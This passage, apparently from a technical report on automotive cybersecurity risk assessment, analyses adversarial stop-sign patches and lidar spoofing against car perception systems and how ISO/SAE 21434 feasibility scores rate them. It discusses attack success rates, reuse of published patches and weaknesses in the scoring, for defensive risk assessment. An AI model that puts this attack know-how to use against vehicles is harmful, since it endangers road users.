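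In one study, researchers tested five combinations of three published attack designs, all meant to make a detector miss a stop sign, and four detectors. They printed the altered signs at full size, filmed them on a real road from 45 to 4 metres away, and measured the detection rate in each of nine distance bands. They then drove a simulated car towards a stop sign, randomly deleting detections to match the measured rates. The car had a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo system and conventional speed and steering controllers. They made ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph and counted how often the car crossed the stop line.

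The attacks succeeded in 5% to 71% of images, depending on the combination, but they never made the car run the stop sign. In each case the tracker had already registered the sign by the time the car had to brake. For example, one attack on the YOLO v3 detector succeeded in 53% of images on average, but the detector still recognised the sign in 90% of images between 15 and 20 metres, just before the braking point at 30 mph.

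The 71% figure, for an attack on the older YOLO v2 detector, would be a particularly misleading basis for a rating. It is an average over nine distance bands, and most of it comes from the five farthest, where the detector never recognised the stop sign even without the patch. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector recognised the patched sign slightly more often than the clean one. The patch did reduce detection within 10 metres, but a car at 25 mph needs about that distance to stop, so it would already have been braking.

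The zero-violation result doesn't hold in all settings. Wang and colleagues (2023) repeated the test at 35 mph with one attack on the YOLO v5 detector and varied the tracker and the brakes. The car always stopped when it braked hard, but it ran the sign in up to half of the runs when it braked gently, at 3.4 metres per second squared. At that rate it needs about 36 metres to stop, and the attack hid the sign in nearly every image at that distance. Gentle braking is desirable for comfort in ordinary traffic, but it leaves the car less time to recover from an error.

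They also redesigned the attacks to concentrate on the distances that matter for braking. This raised the violation rate by around 70 percentage points on average. For YOLO v5 at 35 mph, the violation rate went from 0% to 100%, while the average success rate per image rose only from 41% to 62%. At 25 mph, the redesigned attack caused violations in 10% of runs, and only after a further adjustment.

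Attacks were more effective against pedestrian detection than against stop-sign detection. In simulated tests with a printed T-shirt that hides its wearer from the detector, the existing attack led to a collision in 47% of runs on average, and the redesigned one in 82%. For the existing attack, the rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on speed and detector. The collision rate can therefore be far below the rate of misread images or almost equal to it, so an analyst can't apply a standard discount to estimate one from the other.

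All of these attacks relied on full access to the detector, and Wang and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that the effect on real vehicles remained unclear. Because the simulator deleted detections at random, it may also have produced fewer long streaks of misses than would occur on a real road.

### Commercial cars and the signs they remember

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed that altered speed limit signs could consistently fool a commercial car in real driving conditions. Evidence from one system can't show how common the problem is. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four popular car models, all from model year 2023 or 2024.

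Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, with one car doing both. For each of these five functions, the researchers tried three attack designs, each in two versions made with different publicly available models. They tested all 30 combinations, driving past each sign three times. They drove on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, at 5 mph, starting about 50 metres from the sign. An attack counted as successful if the car didn't display the sign when the driver needed it.

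Every car displayed the unaltered signs on every pass. Of the 30 attack combinations, 28 never worked. The other two, both against stop sign recognition in the same car, worked on all three passes. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred from one research model to another.

The researchers also found that some of the cars keep a sign in memory after it disappears. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. A tracker would normally have dropped the sign within about three seconds, but these cars kept it until they had passed its position.

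This memory makes it harder to hide a real sign and easier to make the car detect a false one. An attacker hiding a real sign has to succeed in every period in which the car could recognise and store it, while a false sign has to be detected in only one period. If there are m such periods and the attack succeeds independently with probability f in each, hiding succeeds with probability fᵐ and showing a false sign succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ. With f at 50% and five periods, these probabilities are about 3% and 97%, respectively.

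Wang and colleagues (2024) used a version of this formula to recalculate the success of earlier attacks on research models, averaging over ordinary road speeds and different memory times. For hiding attacks with full access to the model, they got the following results:

| Attack design | Average success per image | Calculated success per pass |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
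| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

FTE and RP2 have reasonable success rates per image but rarely succeed over a whole pass. When the attacker designed the patch on a different model, SIB's hiding attack had a per-pass success rate of 12.4%, compared with 64.2% for its false-sign attack. A manufacturer that tests only for hidden signs could therefore miss the attack that is more likely to succeed. A false sign may also make the car stop unexpectedly with traffic behind it. Because this consequence differs from that of a hidden sign, the false-sign attack needs its own damage scenario and impact rating.

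Memory alone probably doesn't explain the results for the four cars. The one car without such memory resisted all six patched stop signs, and the one car the attacks fooled had it. Wang and colleagues (2024) describe memory only as one potential major factor, and as outsiders they couldn't inspect the cars' models.

The low speed may have made the attacks look weaker. At 5 mph a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, and at 30 mph it takes less than four. Suppose a patch hides the sign in 90% of one-second periods. By the formula, the sign would stay hidden for the whole approach about 10% of the time at 5 mph and about 66% of the time at 30 mph.

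The tests also measured whether a symbol appeared on a display, not whether the car braked. A driver who sees the stop sign will stop whether or not the symbol lights up, so the direct harm in such a car may be small. The same failure could send a self-driving vehicle through the junction without stopping. The results don't apply directly to attacks that make one sign look like another, as in the 2019 work. The effect of those attacks would depend on whether a later reading overwrites the one in memory, which the researchers left to future studies.

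### Spoofing a lidar on a moving vehicle

For *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) built a system that follows a moving vehicle and aims spoofing pulses at its lidar. They demonstrated spoofing against a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h, which weakens the objection that laser spoofing works only on a stationary sensor in a laboratory.

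However, when they used spoofing to hide an object from a vehicle running Autoware, they drove at 5 km/h on a private road at night to avoid damage. By *SAFARI*'s rule, hitting a parked car would be rated S1 at 5 km/h and S3 at 60 km/h. An analyst justifying a severe rating therefore has to combine evidence that the spoofing works on a fast vehicle with evidence from a slow one of how the driving software then responds. This inference is reasonable, but the faster vehicle also needs much more distance to stop, and the attacker has to keep the object hidden for a different length of time.

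Vehicle-level tests are still scarce relative to the number of attacks. Grosse and Alahi (2024), in *A qualitative AI security risk assessment of autonomous vehicles*, reviewed over 170 papers and introduced qualitative measures for the exposure and severity of attacks on AI components. Unlike a TARA's impact rating, their approach rates exposure separately. They call for more realistic security evaluations and list system-based studies among the areas needing more research. Until more such studies exist, severity judgements for many attacks will have to rely on results for isolated components, and a qualitative scale can make those results look more comparable than they are.

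### What a 5% success rate amounts to

Suppose a maker has good data showing that a patched sign causes a missed stop on only 5% of passes. If the passes are independent, the chance that at least one of 60 cars misses the stop is about 95% (1 − 0.95^60), and the average number of missed stops is three. On a road with many automated vehicles, 60 passes might take less than a day.

Whether a 5% success rate is low depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who would be satisfied with any crash can put up the patch and wait, but one who wants to harm a particular person who drives past once has a 19 in 20 chance of failing.

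A similar calculation applies when no attack has succeeded. If the true success rate were 9.5% per pass, 30 passes without a success would still happen about 5% of the time, so 30 clean trials leave an upper 95% bound of about 9.5%. At that rate, the probability of at least one missed stop in 60 independent passes is over 99%, so a maker's 30 clean test drives don't rule out a sign that is almost certain to cause a missed stop within a week.

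The published experiments are small by this standard. In the 2023 simulation, ten runs at a given speed without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 26%. In the commercial cars, three failures out of three are compatible with a true success rate as high as about 63%, and three successes out of three with a rate as low as 37%. Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that a few more attempts would be unlikely to change the results, because the car already has many chances to recognise the sign during each drive. That is plausible for the conditions they tested.

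A maker would need 59 passes without a successful attack to bring the upper bound down to 5%, and 299 to bring it down to 1%. Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated that just 30 attempts per sign would take at least ten hours, during which the light would change completely. Simulation can provide enough trials more easily, but the result is only as good as the simulated camera and road.

### When many cars share one model

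The calculation for 60 cars assumes that the passes are independent, which is wrong for cars that run the same model. The same trained weights give the same output for the same image, so a patch that fools one car in low evening sun will probably fool an identical car a few seconds later.

Imagine a patch that always fools 5% of car models and never fools the others. If 60 cars of the same randomly chosen model drive past it, the average number of missed stops is again three, but there is a 95% chance that all 60 cars stop and a 5% chance that none do. With independent passes, the chance of at least one missed stop was 95%, but more than ten would have been extremely unlikely. The average success rate is the same in both cases, so a risk assessment that records only the average can't distinguish occasional errors from the failure of a whole fleet.

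The results for commercial cars look more like the shared failure. Each combination worked on either all three passes or none, so 6.67% is the share of combinations that worked, not the chance that a given car will miss a sign. Most of the tested functions had an observed rate of zero. The maker of the one vulnerable car faces an attack that worked on every pass with two of six patched stop signs.

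Real traffic falls somewhere between these cases, because distance, dirt on the lens and other vehicles vary from pass to pass even if the model doesn't. Thirty drives with one car on one afternoon may therefore give much less information than 30 independent trials, which would make the 9.5% upper bound too low for other conditions. A maker would usually learn more by varying the light, speed and approach than by repeating the same drive.

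A software update that changes the perception model can make a whole fleet vulnerable or resistant to an adversarial patch at once, and a success rate measured before the update may no longer apply. An attacker can also reprint the pattern and put it up in another city, where vehicles running the same model will encounter it.

### Where to put the success rate

A TARA has a field for impact and one for feasibility, but none for success rate. Analysts could account for the success rate by lowering the impact, lowering the feasibility, or reporting the rate separately. The table applies these options to a patch with severe impact, medium feasibility and a 5% success rate per pass, using the standard's example matrix and assuming that a lowered rating drops by one level.

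| Option | Impact | Feasibility | Risk value | Success rate visible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the impact | Major | Medium | 3 | No |
| Lower the feasibility | Severe | Low | 3 | No |
| Report it separately | Severe | Medium | 4 | Yes |

Breier and Hou advise rating impact from the consequence alone, which supports leaving the rating unchanged when an attack works only some of the time. Lowering it has some logic, since a small chance of death is better than certain death. But HEAVENS scores its safety levels 1000, 100, 10 and 0. If an analyst multiplied the score by the success rate, a fatal attack that works 5% of the time would get 50, less than the 100 for an attack that always causes severe injuries that the victim will probably survive. That might be fair if one car passes an altered sign once, but not if thousands do. Lowering the impact would also be inconsistent with ISO 26262,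 in which a fatal crash remains S3 however rarely it happens.

The analyst has good reason to lower the impact if the vehicle limits how severe the harm can be. If a car always slows to 10 km/h before a junction that its map marks as dangerous, a missed sign there may lead only to a minor collision. In that case the analyst should write a different damage scenario with a lower severity, because the outcome has changed as well as its frequency.

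Lowering the feasibility rating works better when every failed attempt takes effort or exposes the attacker to risk. An attack with a 5% success rate needs 20 attempts on average. Someone who spoofs a lidar from the roadside has to aim at each vehicle and risks attracting attention every time, so a low success rate makes the attack harder. With a patch, the attacker does the work once, and each passing vehicle is another attempt. Ghosh's robustness factor, which includes the model's resistance in the feasibility rating, would need to allow for this difference. Otherwise, a patch on a busy road could look much harder to exploit than it is.

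Reporting the success rate separately is probably the best default. The impact still describes the harm and the feasibility still describes the effort, so others can compare the ratings with those for ordinary attacks. The drawback is that the matrix doesn't include the success rate, so two threats with a risk value of 4 would tie even if one works on nearly every pass and the other on one in 20. Some scores designed for attacks on learned systems include effectiveness in the formula for this reason. Within a TARA, the maker could use the success rate to decide which tied threat to deal with first.

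The success rate would need to come with the attack design, the outcome that counted as a success, the numbers of trials and successes, the upper bound, the model version, and the speed and light during the tests. The design matters because a low rate for one design is weak evidence about the next. In the 2023 simulation, the original patch caused no violations at 35 mph, but a redesigned patch in the same paper worked in every run. A maker that had accepted the risk because of the 0% result would have had to reassess it.

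## Rating feasibility by the effort an attacker needs

Designing an adversarial patch that works on a stop sign may take months, but printing a copy takes an afternoon. The attack-potential method in ISO/SAE 21434 rates feasibility by this kind of effort. An analyst scores each attack path on five requirements and adds up the points. A higher total means the attack is less feasible.

### Five factors and one sum

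Breier and Hou reproduce the example values from Annex G of the standard:

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0; up to a week 1; up to a month 4; up to six months 17; longer 19 |
| Specialist expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0; restricted 3; confidential 7; strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
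| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

A sum of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

Elapsed time covers the whole job, from finding a weakness to developing an exploit and using it. For the other factors, the definitions from EVITA, an earlier European project on vehicle security, illustrate the levels. As Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe them, restricted knowledge is shared between organisations, the next level stays inside one organisation, and only a few people have the most closely guarded knowledge. An expert knows attack techniques, hardware and cryptography, while a proficient attacker is only familiar with the system's security behaviour. The window of opportunity depends on how long the attacker needs access and to how many targets. Specialised equipment is fairly easy to get, but bespoke equipment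 has to be made specially.

The method comes from ISO/IEC 18045, which describes how to evaluate the security of IT products. EVITA's version names each band after the attack potential an attack requires: basic (0–9), enhanced-basic (10–13), moderate, high and beyond-high. The vehicle standard's "high feasibility" therefore covers the two lowest levels of attack potential. The terms are easy to confuse because an attack that requires "high" attack potential has low feasibility.

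EVITA also gives 10 points for an attack that takes up to six months, where the vehicle standard's example gives 17.

### Rating a patch and a lidar spoofer

Suppose an attacker wants to design the first patch that makes a particular car miss a stop sign. The rating below assumes that this takes an expert more than one month but no more than six, including test prints and drives. It also assumes that a pattern designed on public models also works on the car, so the attacker needs no confidential information. The attacker needs only an ordinary computer and printer. The sign stands unguarded on a public road.

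In the copied-patch attack, someone has already published a pattern that works on this car, so a layman can print it and stick it on a sign within a day.

An electronics expert takes up to a month to build and test a lidar spoofing device. They need details of the sensor's pulse timing, which count as restricted knowledge because the maker gives them only to customers. They have a line of sight to each vehicle only briefly, so the opportunity is moderate. The laser and its timing electronics count as specialised equipment, the category in which Breier and Hou put oscilloscopes and electromagnetic pulse generators.

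| Factor | New patch | Copied patch | New lidar spoofer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 17 | 0 | 4 |
| Expertise | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Opportunity | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Sum | 23 | 0 | 21 |
| Feasibility | Low | High | Low |
| Risk value if impact is severe | 3 | 5 | 3 |

These levels are assumptions for illustration, and small changes to them can greatly change the rating. If the new patch took four weeks instead of five, its sum would fall from 23 to 10 and its feasibility would rise from low to high. An attack that needs an expert but scores no points for knowledge, opportunity or equipment can't be rated medium, because its sum is at most 10 if it takes up to a month and at least 23 if it takes longer. These points would therefore not reproduce the medium rating that Pavlitska and colleagues gave their sticker.

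The jump at one month also affects which attack is rated harder. With EVITA's 10 points for up to six months, the new patch would score 16, a medium rating, while the lidar spoofer would stay at 21. The patch would then be rated clearly easier than the spoofer instead of slightly harder. Benyahya and colleagues avoid this in TARA 2.0 by scoring every factor from 0 to 3, so elapsed time can't outweigh the others.

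The lidar rating is just as sensitive. An attacker might work out the pulse timing from a sensor they have bought. The knowledge would then count as public, and the sum would fall to 18, which means medium feasibility. If the target is moving fast and the opportunity is difficult, the sum rises to 27, which means very low feasibility.

### Designing an attack and reusing it

The new patch and the copied patch put the same object on the same sign, and only the design work separates their ratings.

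Breier and Hou found the same problem in attacks on vehicle hardware. They rated four attacks, each for a first attacker and for a follower who has the published procedure and the same equipment. One attack uses an electromagnetic pulse to disrupt a control unit while it checks its software. With unlimited access to a unit, the first attacker gets 27 points (very low feasibility) and the follower gets 11 (high). A follower with workshop access gets 15 (medium), and one who has to remove and reinstall the unit unnoticed gets 21 (low). The same attack can therefore receive any of the four feasibility ratings, and for major impact its risk value ranges from 1 to 4.

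Their solution is to rate the follower by default, unless evidence shows that the preparatory work must be repeated for each unit. Vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade, which gives attackers plenty of time to share procedures and extracted secrets. Some first attackers may also want to share them. EVITA's list of motives includes publishing a successful attack to gain a reputation as a hacker.

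The case for rating an attack by the effort needed to copy it is stronger for a patch than for the hardware attacks. Someone copying the electromagnetic attack still needs the equipment and expertise, whereas someone copying a patch needs only a printer. Designing and copying a patch are two attack paths to the same threat scenario, so under the standard's example rule the higher feasibility rating counts. When someone publishes a working pattern, the risk value rises from 3 to 5, although the car hasn't changed. A maker that rated the feasibility of a new patch as low needs to watch for such publications, or it won't notice when its rating is out of date.

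However, a follower can only reuse an attack that works. Wang and colleagues (2024) tested patch attacks on commercial cars and nearly all of them failed, so a patch that fooled a research model doesn't justify a high rating for every car. Under Breier and Hou's rules, analysts use the points for a follower until the maker has evidence of resistance. If the impact is major or severe and the attack extends beyond one unit, that evidence must come from tests on hardware and software representative of production, and a supplier's summary isn't enough.

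Breier and Hou say that sensor spoofing needs its own interpretation of feasibility, so applying their rules to perception is an extrapolation. Doing so would also give many perception threats a high initial rating, making the ratings less useful for setting priorities. They acknowledge that their ten case studies can't show whether the method requires too much evidence, because all were successful attacks.

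For sign patches, the stricter rule still seems reasonable. A maker can print the published patterns and drive past them, which costs little compared with developing a car. If none of them works across a wide range of speeds and lighting conditions, the maker has grounds for a lower rating, at least until someone publishes a new design or the model changes. Testing for lidar spoofing is more expensive because the maker has to build or buy a spoofer.

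### How much protection a secret model gives

The new patch scores no points for knowledge, on the assumption that its pattern transfers from a public model. If the pattern did not transfer and the attacker needed the car's own trained weights, known only to a few people at the supplier, the sum would rise by 11 points to 34, which is a feasibility rating of very low.

In tests on commercial cars, secrecy did not protect the one vulnerable car from the two patches that fooled it, so an analyst should give no points for secrecy there. Secrecy may have helped the other cars, but the attacks could also have failed because of sign memory or some other part of the system. An analyst who attributes all of these failures to secrecy might count the same protection twice.

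A failed transfer doesn't rule out an attacker with better access, either. Anyone can buy a car or a spare control unit and try to extract the model. Breier and Hou note that power use and similar physical signals can reveal a neural network's parameters, and that researchers have also recovered them by inducing faults. They rate knowledge as public unless evidence shows that the attack requires controlled information that can't be obtained from a unit of the same type. Under this rule, a maker can't claim 11 points just because its weights are confidential.

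Analysts should count the effort of extracting the model under the other factors. Suppose a hardware expert spends a month getting the model out of a unit with specialised equipment, and a machine-learning expert spends another month designing a patch for it. The complete attack path gets 17 points for time, 8 for multiple experts and 4 for equipment. The total of 29 corresponds to very low feasibility, so secrecy gives real protection against the first attacker. But every car of the type probably runs the same weights, so one extraction is enough for all of them. Once someone publishes the finished patch, the next attacker needs neither the weights nor the experts.

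### Access and skill on a public road

The opportunity score for attacks on control units depends on who the attacker is. Breier and Hou give 0 points to an owner with unlimited access and 10 to a stranger who would have to remove a unit unnoticed. Everyone has equal access to a stop sign, so almost every patch attack gets 0 and the score barely distinguishes them. The score is more useful for lidar spoofing, where the attacker needs a clear view of each target.

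The factor also doesn't measure how many people an attack can reach. EVITA includes the number of targets an attacker must access for an attack to work, but an attacker who alters one sign can affect every car that passes it.

The usual descriptions of expertise fit learned perception poorly. EVITA defines an expert as someone who knows about cryptography and security algorithms, which a patch designer may never use. A machine-learning student could count as a layman in vehicle security and still know how to design a patch. Analysts would rate attacks more consistently if they agreed beforehand that expertise here means experience with training and attacking neural networks.

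Published attack code reduces the skill required, but skill affects the score less than time does. If the code lets a proficient attacker do an expert's job, the sum for the new patch falls from 23 to 20, which is still low. Even for a layman who needs up to six months, the sum is 17, which is medium. The rating becomes high only if the tools also reduce the work to a month or less. Such a reduction is quite plausible, since software can automate much of the trial and error in designing a pattern.

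Even the equipment rating for a patch is open to interpretation. "Standard" is the better choice, because the rating should reflect how hard the equipment is to get, and an attacker with a printer can easily make a patch. An analyst could instead call the equipment bespoke because someone has to make the pattern specially. That would add 7 points and bring the new patch's total to 30, which corresponds to very low feasibility.

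An attacker can make a car miss a stop sign without a patch, by putting a bag over the sign. Breier and Hou's rule for such cases is that one attack path dominates another if it can cause at least the same damage scenarios and requires no more of any of the five factors. The bag scores 0 on every factor, so if the damage scenario is simply "the car enters the junction without stopping", the patch can't raise the risk any further. If the maker can't prevent the bag attack, it has little reason to analyse the patch in detail.

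This is a good argument against treating every patch as an extraordinary threat. However, a bag hides the sign from human drivers too, and one of them will probably report it. A patched sign may look normal to them and stay up for weeks. None of the five factors measures how long an attack can go unnoticed, so the points make the two attacks look more similar than they are.

### The precedent of fake fingerprints and faces

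A fingerprint scanner can accept a silicone copy of a finger, and a face recognition system can accept a mask. As with a patched stop sign, the sensor records the object correctly but the recognition software misidentifies it. ISO/IEC 19989 sets out how to evaluate the security of biometric systems, building on the same evaluation framework as ISO/IEC 18045. ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers how to test and report attacks in which someone presents a fake to the sensor.

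Biometric evaluation distinguishes the effort of finding an attack from the effort of using it. To make a fake finger, an attacker first has to find a material and a casting method that the scanner accepts. To use the method, they then have to get a particular person's fingerprint and cast a copy. Breier and Hou explain that smart-card evaluators also rate the two separately, as identification (creating an attack and showing that it works) and exploitation (using the known method on another card). ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't make this distinction.

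A vehicle maker could rate identification and exploitation separately with the points it already uses. The patch would get 23 for identification and 0 for exploitation, and lidar spoofing would get 21 for identification. With a published design, a proficient attacker might build the lidar spoofing device in a week using public information, while the points for opportunity and equipment would stay the same. Its exploitation score would be 1 + 3 + 0 + 4 + 4 = 12, so both attacks would have high feasibility for someone repeating them. However, the lidar attacker would still have to get equipment and aim at each vehicle. If the opportunity were rated difficult, the sum would rise to 18, which is medium feasibility.

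The maker should report the two sums separately, with the date on which someone last checked for published attacks. Adding them would give a copied patch 23 points for design work that the person copying it never does. The exploitation sum would set the rating if a working attack is public, and the identification sum would show how much effort the next design is likely to take.

The precedent has limits. A fake finger normally works for one enrolled person, so the attacker has to repeat some of the work for each victim. A patch needs no information about its victims and can affect any car that runs the same model. Points for exploitation therefore reflect a limit on the spread of a fingerprint attack that a patch doesn't have. Evaluators can also test a fingerprint scanner with a finger at a fixed distance, whereas a car has to recognize a sign from many distances and in many kinds of light.

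The reporting rules are easier to apply to vehicles. ISO/IEC 30107-3 requires separate error rates for each type of fake, so a good average can't hide one material that regularly fools the scanner. Vehicle makers could likewise report a separate error rate for each patch design.

### How well analysts agree

People choose the levels that determine the point values, so the method is less objective than it looks. Benyahya and colleagues found that six of the seven steps in a standard TARA depend on expert opinion. They also cite a workshop study by Khastgir and colleagues, in which experience and cultural bias influenced the results of hazard analyses. That study concerned safety ratings, but analysts in a TARA make similar judgements.

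*A supplier’s perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment* (Greiner, Massierer and colleagues, 2022) discusses the difficulty of rating feasibility realistically and consistently, based on a supplier's first months of using the standard. According to Breier and Hou, the paper reports that the attack-potential method gives inconsistent results that often don't match reality, and that analysts understand the window of opportunity in very different ways. Greiner and colleagues proposed modified scales. Kamtam and colleagues, whom Breier and Hou also cite, found that the window of opportunity doesn't distinguish remote attacks from physical ones, and they estimate it by simulation instead.

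This is evidence that analysts disagree, but it doesn't show how often or by how much. Breier and Hou designed their explicit rules partly to improve consistency, but they haven't tested whether the rules do so and leave a study with independent teams for future work. For learned perception, such a study could give several teams the same patch, car and test results. Without shared test results, it would be hard to know whether the teams disagreed about the method or about whether the patch works.

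Teams could also reduce some disagreements by specifying, before they choose any levels, whether the attacker is designing or copying the patch, which model the attacker can access, and whether a working pattern is already public. Two analysts who make different assumptions may reach scores of 23 and 0 even if they agree on everything in the scoring table.

### What automated tools do

Makers have begun to automate the ratings. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents DefenseWeaver, which uses large language models to build and rate attack trees. An attack tree breaks an attacker's goal into steps, some of which are alternatives while others have to happen together. The user supplies the threat scenario and a diagram of the system that includes its hardware, software and connections. One model-based agent proposes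 attack steps for each component, another joins them into a tree and checks that they fit, and a third rates them.

According to the preprint version, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) released under the same title, the rating agent chooses points for the five factors at each step and gives a short explanation. Beforehand, the software searches a library of about 5,000 expert scores for similar steps and adds the closest matches to the agent's instructions. This should make new ratings more consistent with old ones, but it may also repeat old mistakes. If the library has no good match for a patch on a road sign, the closest match could be a physical attack on a control unit, where the attacker has much less access.

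DefenseWeaver then combines the steps by taking the highest score for each factor when every step is necessary. Among alternatives, it keeps the one with the lowest total. The rule for alternatives works well for the patch if the tree includes both designing and copying it, because copying has the lower total, 0 points. If neither the model nor the library contains the published pattern, the tree may include only the design path, which scores 23 points.

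Taking the highest score can underestimate the effort when steps follow one another. In the extraction example, each expert needs one month, so the highest score for time is 4, but the whole attack takes two months and should get 17. The tool would also count a hardware expert and a machine-learning expert as one, with 6 points instead of 8. It would give the path 14 points (medium feasibility), while rating the complete path gives 29 (very low). EVITA's rule, which uses the lowest feasibility rating among the necessary steps, would also give medium.

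Yang and colleagues report that DefenseWeaver has generated more than 8,200 attack trees and is already part of the cybersecurity systems of Xiaomi and the supplier United Automotive Electronic Systems. In four vehicle projects, it helped testers find 11 attack paths that worked in practice, and the manufacturers and suppliers have since fixed the flaws. In two of the cars, the same route through the network received different ratings because one car ran an outdated software library and the other had an exposed debugging interface.

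These tests support the claim that the tool can find workable attacks, but they are weaker evidence that its feasibility ratings are accurate. The testers treated only paths rated medium or higher as candidates for testing, so they didn't check whether the low-rated paths were really difficult. In an example network, DefenseWeaver rated the feasibility of 56 of 101 threat scenarios as low or very low. If some of those ratings were too low, a maker that also tested only paths rated medium or higher might never find out.

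Yang and colleagues had seven security professionals score attack trees made by DefenseWeaver and by one another on a scale of 1 to 4. The tool's trees scored 105% higher for novelty and about 44% higher for how well they matched the system, and each took less than half a minute to generate. Some of the experts' trees included components that didn't exist or treated two different control units as nearly the same. The reviewers judged the quality of the trees but didn't compare the feasibility points with the effort that real attacks had taken.

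The four vehicle projects covered two door-control units, a cockpit computer and a keyless entry system, none of which involved learned perception. Yang and colleagues described such systems by extending an existing file format with details of operating systems, software components, chips, debugging interfaces and network connections. These details don't show how a trained model responds to a patch. A maker that wanted to rate the stop sign attack would have to add the sign as an entry point and supply its own test results.

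## Rating feasibility with CVSS exploitability scores

Copying a published patch takes so little effort that its feasibility is rated high under the attack-potential method. The other two example methods in ISO/SAE 21434 usually give the same patch the lowest rating. One uses part of a CVSS score, and the other depends only on how remotely the attacker can act. Both are quicker than adding up points for time and expertise, because the analyst makes at most four choices.

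### The formula and its bands

FIRST, a non-profit that supports computer security incident response teams, owns CVSS and publishes its formulas. A version 3.1 base score combines the harm a flaw can do with an exploitability score. A TARA has its own impact rating, so analysts need only the second part:

Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

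The analyst chooses a level for each metric, and each level has a fixed value.

| Metric | What it describes | Levels and values |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How remote the attacker can be | Network 0.85; adjacent 0.62; local 0.55; physical 0.20 |
| Attack complexity | Whether success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control | Low 0.77; high 0.44 |
| Privileges required | Access rights the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85; low 0.62; high 0.27 |
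| User interaction | Whether another person has to take part | None 0.85; required 0.62 |

An internet attack that works reliably, without an account or a victim's help, gets the maximum score: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. The minimum is 0.12. The standard's example bands divide this range into four nearly equal parts. A score from 0.12 to 1.05 means very low feasibility, 1.06 to 1.99 low, 2.00 to 2.95 medium and 2.96 to 3.89 high.

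With the values in the table, the internet attack just described is the only one of the 48 possible combinations of levels that reaches the high band.

The third method uses the attack vector alone. Breier and Hou give the mapping, which mostly agrees with the best rating each vector can get from the formula:

| Attack vector | Highest exploitability score | Best rating by formula | Rating by vector alone |
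|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 3.89 | High | High |
| Adjacent | 2.84 | Medium | Medium |
| Local | 2.52 | Medium | Low |
| Physical | 0.91 | Very low | Very low |

### Why a physical attack can't score above 0.91

For a physical attack vector, the highest possible score is 8.22 × 0.20 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.91, which is below the 1.05 limit for very low feasibility. If an analyst classes a roadside patch as a physical attack, the other three metrics can't change its rating. A patch that works only in certain light might count as high complexity, which would lower its score to 0.52 but leave it in the same band.

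FIRST gives physical attacks a low value because it assumes that a flaw has more potential attackers if they can exploit it across a network. This reasoning makes sense for a control unit inside a locked car, since an attacker has to get into each car separately. It makes much less sense for a stop sign, which anyone can walk up to.

The formula also barely distinguishes designing a patch from copying one. FIRST tells scorers to assume that the attacker has already found the vulnerability, and no metric measures how many months or experts an attack requires. Preparation can count towards high complexity, so a new patch might score 0.52 and a copied one 0.91. For severe impact, publication of a working pattern raised the risk value from 3 to 5 with attack-potential points, but the value stays at 2 with the exploitability score.

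That difference can decide whether the maker acts on a risk. In Breier and Hou's experience, organisations commonly reduce risks with a value of 3 or more. They applied the vector-based method to a representative gateway unit, and all seven physical attack paths got a 1 or a 2. One of them was an open debug port through which an attacker could read a secret shared by every vehicle of the type. An organisation with that threshold would have derived no security requirement from any of the seven. Nor would it derive one from an adversarial patch that can cause a fatal crash, whether or not anyone had tested the patch on the car.

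The attack vector can also affect how thoroughly engineers work on a threat. The standard includes an example scheme with four cybersecurity assurance levels, based on impact and attack vector, which set the rigour of activities such as testing. A physical vector gets the lowest level available for each impact, which is 1 for moderate or major impact and 2 for severe. A maker that rates feasibility with attack-potential points but uses this scheme for assurance could therefore rate a copied patch as highly feasible and still test for it lightly.

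### Which attack vector light belongs to

A patch may not count as a physical attack under CVSS. FIRST reserves that category for attacks that require someone to touch or manipulate the vulnerable component. Someone who puts a patch on a stop sign touches the sign, but the vulnerable component is the perception network in a car that may be 50 metres away.

The other categories don't fit either. A local attacker can read, write or run something on the system. An adjacent attacker reaches the component through a nearby or restricted network, such as Bluetooth or Wi-Fi. The version 3.1 *User Guide* explains that FIRST widened this category to include private networks that span long distances, so "adjacent" refers more to networks than to distance. A camera or lidar receives light from whatever is in front of it, without any network connection to the attacker.

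The analyst therefore has to choose by analogy. The best analogy for lidar spoofing is probably Bluetooth, because in both cases the attacker has to be within range and send a signal the receiver accepts. As an adjacent attack with low complexity, lidar spoofing scores 8.22 × 0.62 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 2.84, which means medium feasibility. The analogy isn't perfect, because a Bluetooth unit can reject devices the owner hasn't paired, whereas a lidar has to receive light from the whole scene it scans.

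Another analyst might classify the attack vector as physical because the attacker must stand at the roadside with a laser. The score is then 0.91 and the feasibility very low. If the impact is severe, the first analyst gets a risk value of 4 and the second gets 2 for the same attack. A third might accept the adjacent vector but rate the attack complexity as high because a moving sensor is hard to hit, which gives a score of 1.62, low feasibility and a risk value of 3.

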